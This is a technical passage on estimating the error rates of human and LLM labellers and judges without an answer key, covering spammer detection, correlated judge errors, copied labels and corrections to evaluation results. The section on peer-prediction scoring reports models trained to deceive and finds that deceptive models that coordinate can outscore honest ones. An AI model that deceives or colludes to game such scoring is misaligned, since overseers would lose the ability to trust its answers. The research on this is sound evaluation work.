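Ibrahim and colleagues warn that EM may stop at a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve but that is not the best overall, so the starting values matter. The number of parameters also grows with the square of the number of classes. With 20 labellers and five classes, there are 400 independent error rates to estimate.

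### SpEM: removing trivial labellers during estimation

Raykar and Yu extend the model with an algorithm called SpEM, which looks for trivial labellers while it estimates the labels. It gives each labeller a prior, an initial weighting of the possible error rates:

prior ∝ exp(−λⱼJⱼ²/2)

The prior is highest where J is 0, so it pulls every labeller's estimated J towards 0, the value for a spammer. The strength of this pull, λⱼ, varies by labeller. After EM converges, SpEM updates λⱼ to be roughly inversely proportional to the sum of Jⱼ² and the remaining uncertainty about Jⱼ. The pull on good labellers ends up weak, while the pull on uninformative ones grows each round. SpEM removes a labeller once λⱼ exceeds a tenth of the number of items they labelled, then runs EM again with the remaining labellers.

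The main simulation had five good labellers, with sensitivity and specificity between 0.65 and 0.85, and up to 100 spammers. Each labelled 100 items, half of which were positive. SpEM found about 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for plain EM. Its estimated labels were only slightly more accurate than plain EM's, and the advantage was clearest when spammers made up more than 70% of the labellers.

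Much of the gap in detection comes from the cut-offs. Plain EM has no rule for identifying spammers, so Raykar and Yu counted a labeller as one if the estimated J was between −0.05 and 0.05. With 50 positive and 50 negative items, the measured J of someone tossing a fair coin has a standard error of 0.10, so it would fall within that range only 38% of the time even with a perfect answer key. SpEM's threshold is much higher, corresponding to a J of about 0.25 with 100 items and about 0.1 with 1,000 (own calculation). A wider range would let plain EM catch more spammers too, but it would risk removing weak labellers who respond to the truth. The weakest good labeller in the simulation could have had a J of 0.30, close enough to SpEM's threshold to fall below it by chance.

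Results on real data also suggest that removing annotators makes the final labels only slightly more accurate. On four crowdsourced datasets with known answers, SpEM removed between 1 and 12 annotators per dataset, and its labels were at most one percentage point more accurate than plain EM's. On the bird images, it removed 11 of 39 annotators and its labels were 91% accurate, compared with 90% for EM and 76% for majority vote. Removal is more useful for saving money, because the company can stop paying the annotators it removes.

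In simulations with different prevalences, both algorithms ranked the items less accurately than majority vote did when positives were rare. Raykar and Yu attribute this to having few positive items for estimating sensitivity (five in 100 at a prevalence of 5%).

### When constant labellers hide the rare class

A pool with many constant labellers creates a further problem, because EM usually starts from the labellers' votes. Suppose five labellers as good as C work alongside 45 who, like A, mark everything "fine". If the software starts from each reply's majority label, no reply starts as a violation, because at most five of the 50 labellers flag it. Every μᵢ is 0, so the estimated prevalence is 0. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of 0, so the estimates stay at 0 in every later iteration. Even five constant labellers alongside the five good ones would prevent any reply from getting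 a majority of flags.

Starting from the share of votes is safer, although the initial prevalence is then the average share of flags, 1.35%, instead of the true 5%. The constant labellers get a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so their factor is 1 and they don't influence later rounds. The five good labellers agree often enough to correct the estimate, which rises on average to 3.5% in the second round and 4.7% in the third (own calculation).

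The correction depends on having several informative labellers. If C works with 49 constant labellers, the starting value of μᵢ is 0.02 for each reply that C flags and 0 for the rest. These values average 0.27%, and this estimate never changes. The model's estimate is therefore about three violations among the 1,000 replies instead of 50, with C finding all of them but being wrong about 98% of its flags. With 99 constant labellers, the estimated number of violations would be half as high (own calculation). The estimate changes with the number of constant labellers, even though the replies are the same, because the constant labellers' answers can't confirm C's flags.

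Crowdsourcing projects can come close to this situation even with many good workers, because each item usually goes to only a few people. If 10% of workers are informative and five random workers label each reply, about 92% of replies get at most one informative label (own calculation). Good workers can then confirm each other's flags on only a few replies.

Before it runs the model, the company can prevent much of this by setting aside labellers who have given the same answer to hundreds of replies. It can also use what it knows about the prevalence, p, because the model by Raykar and Yu accepts a prior for p, which acts like a batch of earlier items with known classes. The model also accepts some known answers. The company fixes μᵢ at 0 or 1 for those items, and the model uses them to estimate every labeller's error rates. A few dozen confirmed violations would prevent votes for "fine"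 from erasing the rare class. The company should choose these violations by stratified sampling rather than take only obvious cases, and it should estimate p separately if violations are more common among the known answers than among the replies as a whole.

### MACE and labellers who answer at random

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler model that assumes a labeller may spam on some items and not on others. As Fleisig and colleagues describe it, labeller j gives the correct label for each item with probability θⱼ, called competence. Otherwise, the labeller ignores the item and draws a label from a personal distribution. If a labeller always answers "fine" when spamming, that distribution gives "fine" a probability of 1. MACE estimates θⱼ and the distribution from the labels alone.

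With two classes, competence equals J. The labeller's random answers raise the flag rate equally for violations and fine replies, so the difference between the two rates is θⱼ. C would have a competence of 0.7 and would flag a third of the replies it labelled at random, which gives its actual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 (own calculation). MACE cannot describe an inverted labeller, because competence cannot be negative.

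With more classes, MACE has far fewer parameters than Dawid–Skene, but it assumes that a labeller's errors do not depend on the true class. The strict executive breaks this assumption by systematically moving sites to a stricter category, so MACE would have to treat those ratings as mostly spam.

### Tests on known human spammers

Simulated spammers behave however their programmer chose. To test filters on real ones, Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only two were available with both individual answers and a record of which labellers were spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people each labelled 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and the dataset's quality checks marked 19 of them as spammers. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 207 people answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and 40 were marked as spammers.

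The researchers ranked the annotators by three methods: competence under MACE, average kappa with all other annotators, and CrowdTruth, which measures agreement with other annotators but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. For each method, they removed the annotators with the lowest scores and counted how many annotators it had correctly classified as spammers or genuine.

On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat that baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, and did best at 2–4%, while CrowdTruth quickly fell below it. Since most annotators are genuine, accuracy favours a filter that removes nobody, just as it favours labeller A. Removing people improves this accuracy only if more than half of them are spammers, so at least half of those removed on the survey were genuine, whatever the method or threshold (own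 calculation).

A few spammers stood out from genuine annotators because they gave fixed answers, and most of these were in DICES-350. To find out why the filters missed so many of the others, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. Kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all performed well against spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets, because that answer agrees with many genuine ones. MACE identified these spammers perfectly in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, probably because most survey questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it looked competent.

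Removing more annotators also changed the average labels. The researchers compared each item's average label after filtering with its average among the genuine annotators. Under every method, the gap between the two grew once the filter had removed more than about 5% of the annotators. CrowdTruth widened the gap fastest on DICES-350 and also reduced the variety of answers most.

Some of the spammer records may be wrong, because they were inferred from checks on behaviour, answers and other data. The tests also cover only two datasets, both on matters of opinion, so the 5% figure is not a general rule. On a task with clear answers, a pool might contain far more spammers whom the company could safely remove.

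### Removing or down-weighting on subjective tasks

In DICES-350, a 5% limit allows the company to remove six people, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain. This can still be better than removing more people, because disagreement lowers a genuine annotator's score on all these filters.

Suppose 100 people rate a reply. Ten of them always answer "fine", and 18 of the other 90 find it offensive. The share who find it offensive is 20% among those 90, but the ten constant answers lower it to 18% in the unfiltered data. A filter based on agreement might keep the ten who always answer "fine" and remove ten of the others, including eight who found the reply offensive. The share would then fall to 11%. Giving the ten removed people half weight instead would raise it to about 15%, which is still further from 20% than the unfiltered figure (own calculation).

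Down-weighting is a good default when each item has one correct label and the model has enough data to estimate error rates. It is less suitable when the company wants to know how opinions are distributed, because it reduces the influence of minority views in a way that is easy to miss. Genuine annotators should then count equally, and only those who show signs of carelessness should be excluded. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking the time spent on each task and using test questions with unambiguous answers.

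Pairwise covariances can help with borderline cases. A spammer who answers at random has a covariance near 0 with everyone. A minority who judge replies by a different standard may also have little covariance with the majority, but their covariance with each other should be positive. An average agreement score hides that pattern, so the company should look at the full table before it removes anyone. It should also keep the excluded labels and record why it excluded them, so that others can check whether the filter changed the result. When Fleisig and colleagues asked projects for this information, they found that many had lost it.

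## When AI labellers share their mistakes

The methods for comparing labellers without an answer key depend on conditional independence, which AI labellers often lack. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) give several reasons in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Language models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods, and developers train some models on the output of others. Two such models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

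### Two judges that prefer long replies

Suppose the company adds two judges, F and G, which each flag 90% of short replies and 5% of long ones. Of the 1,000 chatbot replies, 200 are short, and violations are equally common among short and long replies. Each judge therefore flags 22% of the violations and 22% of the fine replies, so both have a Youden's J of 0. The table compares F and G with C and D, two of the informative labellers from the previous section (own calculation).

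| Pair | J | Same label | Kappa between them | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.70 and 0.60 | 81% | 0.17 | 0.020 |
| F and G | 0 and 0 | 89% | 0.67 | 0.116 |

F and G look better than C and D on every measure of agreement. If the company compared C with only F and G, it would find no covariance between C and either of them. The three-labeller formula would then give C a J of 0, even though C is the only informative labeller of the three.

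If a third judge had the same habit, the Dawid–Skene model would fit the three judges' answers perfectly with a prevalence of 20%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. These figures are correct for short replies, but they would appear in the model's output as figures for violations. A company that knew the true prevalence of violations could notice the error, because the formula would give each judge a J of 1.56, which is impossible. Under conditional independence, the covariance of two labellers cannot exceed p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 here (own calculation).

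Real judges differ in how strongly they favour length. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded responses with harmless filler and measured how much it biased the verdicts. The bias rate was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and about 0.13 for the larger MiniMax models.

### The shared-error term

When labellers share mistakes, their covariance has two more terms (own derivation):

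covariance = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂ + p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀

Here c₁ is the covariance of the two labellers' flags among violations, and c₀ is their covariance among fine replies. Both are 0 if the labellers are conditionally independent. For F and G, the J term is 0 and both c₁ and c₀ are 0.116, so all of their covariance comes from shared errors.

When violations are rare, c₀ has nearly all the weight, and a few shared false alarms can distort the comparison. C and D would share about 9.5 false alarms on the 950 fine replies by chance. If they shared ten more, without either making more errors in total, their covariance would rise from 0.020 to 0.030. The three-labeller formula would then give plausible but wrong values of J: 0.86 instead of 0.70 for C, 0.74 instead of 0.60 for D, and 0.41 instead of 0.50 for E, even though E's errors are still independent of the others' (own calculation).

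The company can estimate c₀ directly by having experts confirm that a few hundred replies are fine, then checking whether two labellers raise false alarms on the same ones. This is much easier than estimating c₁, which requires known violations.

### Effective votes

Asking one model the same question several times is a common way to reduce random errors, but the answers usually repeat the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same item, the average of n votes is only as precise as the average of

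effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Yang and colleagues built juries by sampling one model several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges, they estimated ρ at 0.944–0.972 for Qwen3 juries and 0.664–0.706 for MiniMax juries. For *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) collected ten answers per item from seven open models on VerifyBench, where a judge decides whether a response agrees with a reference answer. They measured ρ separately for correct and incorrect responses. The table includes their least and most correlated models under the benchmark's standard prompt. The effective votes for the juries are our own calculations.

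| Judge | ρ | 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, VerifyBench | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| MiniMax juries, LLMBar | 0.664–0.706 | 1.24–1.29 | 1.31–1.37 | 1.36–1.43 | 1.42–1.51 |
| Gemma-3-1B, VerifyBench | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 juries, LLMBar | 0.944–0.972 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.02–1.05 | 1.03–1.05 | 1.03–1.06 |

Ten votes from a Qwen3 jury give little more information than one. The correlation between labellers' errors, ρ, depends on the task and how researchers measure it, so a company should estimate it on its own data. Zhang and Martinez found no clear relation between ρ and model size.

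The jury results fit these figures. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the votes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 43% of the time (own calculation), because majority voting lowers accuracy when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. A formula that assumes independence missed the observed accuracy of such juries on LLMBar by a median of 0.078, while one that includes ρ missed by 0.008. But Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes, so the close fit was partly to be expected.

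Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. Yang and colleagues conclude that using several model families with the same prompt is not enough to make their errors independent.

A low ρ does not show that votes are good, either. If B tossed a new coin for every vote, ρ would be 0 and ten votes would count as ten independent votes, but none would contain any information. For A, whose votes never vary, ρ is undefined.

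### The beta-binomial model

Companies sometimes estimate a judge's error rates from repeated answers, without an answer key. The usual model uses the number of positives among N answers to each item and treats each answer as an independent draw. Positive items then produce counts around N × sensitivity and negative items around N × false positive rate, so fitting the model separates the two groups.

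A model that assumes a judge's answers are independent treats consistency as evidence of accuracy, which fails when the judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of 10%. If its answers were independent, it would flag a fine reply all ten times in only one of ten billion cases, so ten flags would count as proof of a violation under the model. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.9 between its answers, this would happen with about 7.6% of fine replies (own calculation).

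Zhang and Martinez repair this by giving each item its own probability of a positive answer. Some fine replies look like violations to the judge and receive a flag nearly every time, while others almost never do. These probabilities follow a beta distribution whose mean is the sensitivity t for positive items and the false positive rate f for negative ones. The number of positive answers, k, then follows the mixture

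k ~ (1 − p) × BetaBin(N, fs, (1 − f)s) + p × BetaBin(N, ts, (1 − t)s)

where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The extra parameter, ρ, controls how far the items' probabilities spread around the mean. At 0 the model becomes the usual one, and close to 1 the judge gives nearly every item the same answer each time.

Three answers per item are enough if ρ is known. If ρ has to be estimated, the model generally needs five, because four can leave two different solutions. The model also assumes that J is positive. It cannot determine the prevalence when J is 0, and no number of answers lets it determine the error rates when ρ is 1.

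Zhang and Martinez tested both models in 42 settings, one for each combination of seven judges, three prompts and two sets of questions. They compared the models' estimates with error rates calculated from human labels. The sum of the two error rates is 1 − J, so a model that underestimates this sum overestimates J.

| Result | Usual model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| Settings where it overestimated J | 42 of 42 | 26 of 42 |
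| 95% intervals containing the false positive rate, balanced set | 0% | 90% |
| 95% intervals containing the false positive rate, hard set | 0% | 57% |
| Average width of those intervals, balanced set | 0.043 | 0.526 |

The usual model overestimated J by a median of 0.31. The beta-binomial model's median error was 0.13, but its main improvement was that it showed how uncertain the estimates were. An interval that covers half of the possible range may reflect that uncertainty accurately, but it is of little use for choosing between two judges.

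The beta-binomial model also helps less as ρ rises. In simulations with ten answers per item and a true J of 0.75, its average estimate of J was about 0.77 when ρ was 0.5, but about 0.94 when ρ was 0.9. The usual model's estimate at ρ = 0.9 was 0.97. For judges as repetitive as the Qwen3 juries, the extra parameter would probably correct little of the error.

Neither model can identify a nearly trivial judge from its repeated answers alone. Under the standard prompt, Gemma-3-1B had a J of 0.09, and the beta-binomial model's probabilities ranked a correct response above an incorrect one only 56% of the time. In the seven settings where J was zero or negative, the rankings were worse than chance. If the company asked judge F each question ten times and F's slips were independent, the model would again separate the replies into two clear groups, short and long, and estimate J at 0.85 (own calculation).

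In three settings with a J near 0.16, human labels for 5% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated prevalence from 0.286 to 0.030. Zhang and Martinez chose these items to have a mix of classes close to the true one, which gave the model much of the answer, and they acknowledge that a random sample would help less. The human labels did not improve the classification of the remaining items, because the labels add no information about a reply that the judge cannot classify.

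### What agreement cannot establish

Chen and colleagues ask what a company can learn if it makes no assumption about how labellers' errors are related. The share of items that receive a particular combination of answers, r, is

share(r) = (1 − p) × f₀(r) + p × f₁(r)

where f₀(r) is the share of negative items that receive that combination and f₁(r) is the share of positive items. If the answers have nothing to do with the truth, f₀ and f₁ both equal the observed shares, and the equation holds for every p from 0 to 1. The data therefore place no limit on the prevalence. More data would not help, since a valid 95% confidence interval would have to run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

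It also does not help to assume that positive items receive at least as many flags as negative ones, because the two groups could still receive the same number. The company has to rule out that possibility with evidence from outside the labels.

The same argument applies to error rates (own derivation). Any set of answers is consistent with every labeller having a J of 0. It is also consistent with C having a J of 1, if the true violations are exactly the replies C flagged, or a J of −1, if they are exactly the replies C passed. Dawid–Skene avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the labellers' answers are independent given the true label.

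Calibration narrows the range. If an answer key shows that a labeller's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, and the labeller flags a share q of the items, then

(q + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ q/a

C flags 13.5% of the replies. With a = 0.80 and b = 0.90, the prevalence must be between 3.9% and 16.9%. If we could only establish from the key that specificity is at least 0.86, the lower limit would fall to 0, because false alarms could then explain every flag (own calculation).

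Chen and colleagues apply the method to 1,000 texts labelled for toxicity by GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. Experts found 65.0% of the texts toxic. The bounds on this share were 49.7% and 70.7% when calculated from each model's measured sensitivity and specificity. Allowing for sampling error in those rates widened them to 46.8% and 74.4%. With only the number of positive votes per text and the models' average error rates, the bounds were 34.8% and 73.1%, so it is worth storing which model gave which answer.

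GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models, set both bounds in the main analysis, and adding the full pattern of agreement among the models did not narrow the range. The bounds also depend on the error rates being the same in the new data as in the answer key, which may not hold if the topic or language changes.

### Modelling the shared preference

Another approach is to estimate the influences other than quality that affect several judges' scores. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a mixture of the response's quality and hidden influences, such as a shared taste for long answers. One version of the method estimates a few hidden factors that explain the relationships among all the judges' scores, treats the strongest factor as quality, and weights the judges accordingly.

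In tests with 11 to 20 models as judges, this version had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, up to 26.8% below majority voting. On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors it classed as a distraction correlated with length at about 0.49. Results were less consistent on preference datasets. On one of them, SHP, this version was 54.3% accurate, compared with 63.4% for a simple average, although a second version reached 69.5%.

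Treating the strongest factor as quality is risky when a bias is stronger than the signal. In a pool of C, D, E and three judges like F, length would be the strongest factor (own calculation), so the method could give the trivial judges most of the weight. When this is a concern, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor.

### Detecting copied labels

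A company that pays people for their own judgement wants to know whether they are copying a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much workers agree beyond what a model's labels can explain. It is an earlier version of the paper on copied answers mentioned in the first section.

The company has a model label the items, then groups the items by that label. Within each group, it compares a worker with a randomly chosen colleague. The worker gains a point if both give the same answer to an item, and loses a point if the worker's answer to that item matches the colleague's answer to a different item in the group. With two classes, the expected score is twice the average within-group covariance between the two workers' answers (own calculation).

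Suppose the company uses C as its model. Two workers who copy C's labels have a covariance of 0.117, about eight times that of D and E. But within each group the copied labels are all the same, so the covariance and expected score of these two workers are 0. D and E keep 80% of their covariance, because C's labels explain only part of their agreement (own calculation). A worker who always gives the same answer, or answers at random, also has an expected score of 0.

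Copies are rarely this exact, because a chatbot can answer differently each time and the worker may use another model. The strongest guarantee in the paper requires the copied labels to be nearly unrelated to the truth and to one another once the company's model labels are accounted for. Zhang and colleagues found that neither condition held in their data. A weaker condition did hold when the company and the copiers used the same model. Beyond what the model explained, two honest workers agreed with each other more than a copier agreed with an honest worker or another copier. This is enough when workers mix honest answers with copied or random ones, but not when they do the work and then strategically combine their answers with the model's. If the copiers use a different model, their answers can keep much of their covariance and still earn points.

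The experiments used 3,459 social media comments labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows how often a genuine worker scored higher than a cheater, averaged over different mixtures.

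| Dataset | Raw agreement | Dawid–Skene | Same score without model labels | Score with model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 66% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensiveness | 80% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 60% | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| Response comparisons | 65% | 68% | 70% | 85% |

The model's labels made a large difference only for the response comparisons. In the worst tenth of mixtures for this task, the score with model labels reached at most 77%, while all the others were below 50%. Conditions were favourable because the company and the copiers both used GPT-4. Dawid–Skene often did better when there were no copiers. Some genuine workers also scored below the average cheater.

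Rare classes make the score much noisier. For D and E, the score would be about 0.023, but its standard error would be about 0.05 with 73 replies per worker, the average in the toxicity data (own calculation). The method also stops being useful as the company's model improves. If the model were always right, honest workers who erred independently would have no agreement left for the method to reward, so they would score 0, like the copiers.

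### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related idea to models' written answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert reads earns

score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

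added up over the other models. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what the others wrote, so the expert never has to decide whether anything is correct.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all models and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can expect to gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly. Among all equilibria, each model's expected score is also highest when everyone answers honestly. If beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large, varied groups. Neither proof covers models that coordinate their answers.

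In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. The scores came from an expert model with only 135 million parameters, which worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. Only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive, so most answers were honest.

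A larger expert can make the scores worse. In a separate test of whether scores predicted correct answers, the correlation fell from 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With ordinary judging, it rose from −0.02 to 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. A company with a capable judge may therefore do better with ordinary judging.

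A model that gives the same answer to every question should score zero on average, because its answer doesn't help a well-calibrated expert predict the other models' answers. This follows from the scoring formula, but the main experiments tested deceptive answers rather than constant ones, and a real expert may be poorly calibrated.

Copied answers are a greater danger. If two labellers copied the same labels from C, each would have an expected score of 0.571 bits per reply against the other, compared with 0.018 bits for C and D working independently (own calculation). Deceptive models that answer alike can benefit in the same way. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two were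 deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

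## What trivial labels do to evaluation results

When a company evaluates a model, it often publishes only the share of the model's answers that a judge approved. That share depends on both the model's quality and the judge's errors. The closer the judge is to a trivial labeller, the less the share depends on the model's quality.

### How a judge shrinks differences

Suppose that a share θ of a model's answers are good, and that good answers are the positive class. If FPR stands for the judge's false positive rate, the share it approves is

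measured rate = sensitivity × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + J × θ

Every model receives the FPR as a minimum, and only the second term depends on the model's quality. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, the FPR cancels when the company compares them:

measured gap = J × true gap

Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on this result.

For example, a judge that passes 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones has a J of 0.21. If 60% of one model's answers are good and 80% of another's are, the judge passes 87.6% of the first model's answers and 91.8% of the second's. The 20-point gap shrinks to 4.2 points, and both models look good. Detecting the difference as reliably as with correct labels would take about ten times as many answers (own calculation). If J were 0, every model would have the same expected score, and any difference would be due to chance.

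These error rates are realistic. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would still be right about 91% of the time (own calculation).

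The judges' average estimates were still close to the true rates, though consistently too high. The formula explains how a weak judge can appear well calibrated. The judge in the example would give a model with 92.5% good answers a score of 94.4%, an error of about two points. But GPT-4 scored 86.5% on the human labels and Claude Opus 3 scored 95.4%, and the same judge would shrink that 8.9-point gap to 1.9 points (own calculation).

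Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%, but rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%. Its J is 0.37, so it would preserve far more of a true gap than the approving judge, even though its accuracy would be only about 82% (own calculation). Combining judges helped less. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose that threshold.

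### Correcting the measured rate

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. In the example, (0.876 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 gives the correct 60%.

In practice, the company has to estimate the error rates from an answer key. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Apart from small adjustments for limited samples, the 95% interval is

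θ ± (1.96/J) × √[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁]

Here r is the measured rate, n is the number of judged answers, and the key contains m₁ good and m₀ bad answers. The three terms under the square root represent the uncertainty in the measured rate, in the specificity and in the sensitivity. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval based on the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

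The interval widens as the judge gets worse, because the whole square root is divided by J. The table shows this for a model with a true rate of 60%, 1,000 judged answers and a key of 120 good and 80 bad answers. Each judge passes 96% of good answers (own calculation).

| Bad answers passed | J | Measured rate | Margin of error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 61.6% | ±5 points |
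| 50% | 0.46 | 77.6% | ±12 points |
| 75% | 0.21 | 87.6% | ±23 points |
| 90% | 0.06 | 93.6% | ±62 points |
| 96% | 0 | 96.0% | no limit |

When J is 0.06, the interval covers every possible rate. The estimate of J is also so uncertain that it would be negative about 6% of the time, and the correction would then reverse the order of the models. When J is 0, the measured rate is 96% whatever the true rate is, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. Judging more answers cannot help, because the verdicts contain no information about the model.

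The company could instead estimate the model's rate directly from the 200 human labels in the key, if the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's output. The margin would be ±6.8 points, and only the best judge in the table gives a smaller one. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50%, J must exceed 0.71 for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge labels. At a true rate of 5%, J must exceed 0.92 (own calculation).

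Few judges reach this level on difficult tasks. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. None was good enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few human labels with many judge labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The company has the judge label a large set of answers, and has both the judge and people label a small random sample. The estimate is

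θ = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small sample

The part in brackets estimates the judge's bias, so the result is right on average however bad the judge is. But it can be very imprecise. Suppose labeller C flags 13.5% of 10,000 chatbot replies. Experts check a further 200 random replies and find 9 violations (4.5%), while C flags 30 of the same 200 (15%). PPI estimates the violation rate at 13.5% + 4.5% − 15%, or 3.0%. This estimate has just over twice the variance of the experts' 4.5%, because C's many false alarms add more noise than its labels remove (own calculation).

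A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small sample)

The best weight for C is about 0.28, which gives an estimate of 4.1%. With that weight, the experts' 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 250 would without C (own calculation). For a trivial judge the best weight is 0, which leaves the human estimate unchanged. A poor judge therefore does much less damage to weighted PPI than to the correction that divides by J. With the same 200 human labels, the margin of error for weighted PPI would range from ±4.2 points for the best judge in the table to ±6.8 for the trivial one (own calculation).

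Another way to stabilise the estimate is to restrict the judge's error rates to plausible values. The constrained maximum likelihood method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* finds the combination of true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that best fits both the human and the judge labels, with the error rates limited to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled items. If a judge caught eight of ten known failures, for example, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 60% and 88% (own calculation).

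These limits exclude the true value fairly often, so the method introduces some bias while reducing random variation. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all items alike. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A trivial judge provides no such gain because its sensitivity equals its false positive rate, which means the likelihood of the judge-only labels doesn't depend on θ.

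### The limit on label savings

If the judge can label an unlimited number of answers, weighted PPI makes n human labels worth

n/(1 − M²)

labels, where M is the Matthews correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do fundamentally better, because this correlation sets the largest possible saving. They also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, M² cannot exceed one half. At best, such a judge halves the number of human labels needed.

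If 80% of a model's answers are good, a judge whose verdicts are right 80% of the time is no more accurate than one that approves everything. Leaving aside inverted judges, the most informative judge with that accuracy would reject all 20 bad answers in every 100, along with 20 good ones. Its M² would be 0.375, so 100 human labels would be worth 160. If the model improves and the judge is still no more accurate than one that approves everything, the value of 100 labels approaches but never exceeds 200 (own calculation).

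This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. In experiments on the question-answering benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose one model's answers are used as the answer key for a set of better models, which are right wherever the first model is. The better models can differ only on questions the first model got wrong, where a correct answer is marked wrong because it doesn't match the key. If each question has only two possible answers, every wrong answer to those questions matches the key and is marked right, so the best model gets the lowest score.

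The savings almost disappear when a judge is close to trivial. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied judges that estimate workers' ratings and found that the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. At that level, weighted PPI can reduce the standard deviation of an estimate by at most about 4.3%. Calibrating the scores against human labels brought their average to within 0.003 of the workers' average, but replacing every score with a constant did about as well. A judge's average can therefore be correct after calibration even if its individual scores carry almost no information about the answers.

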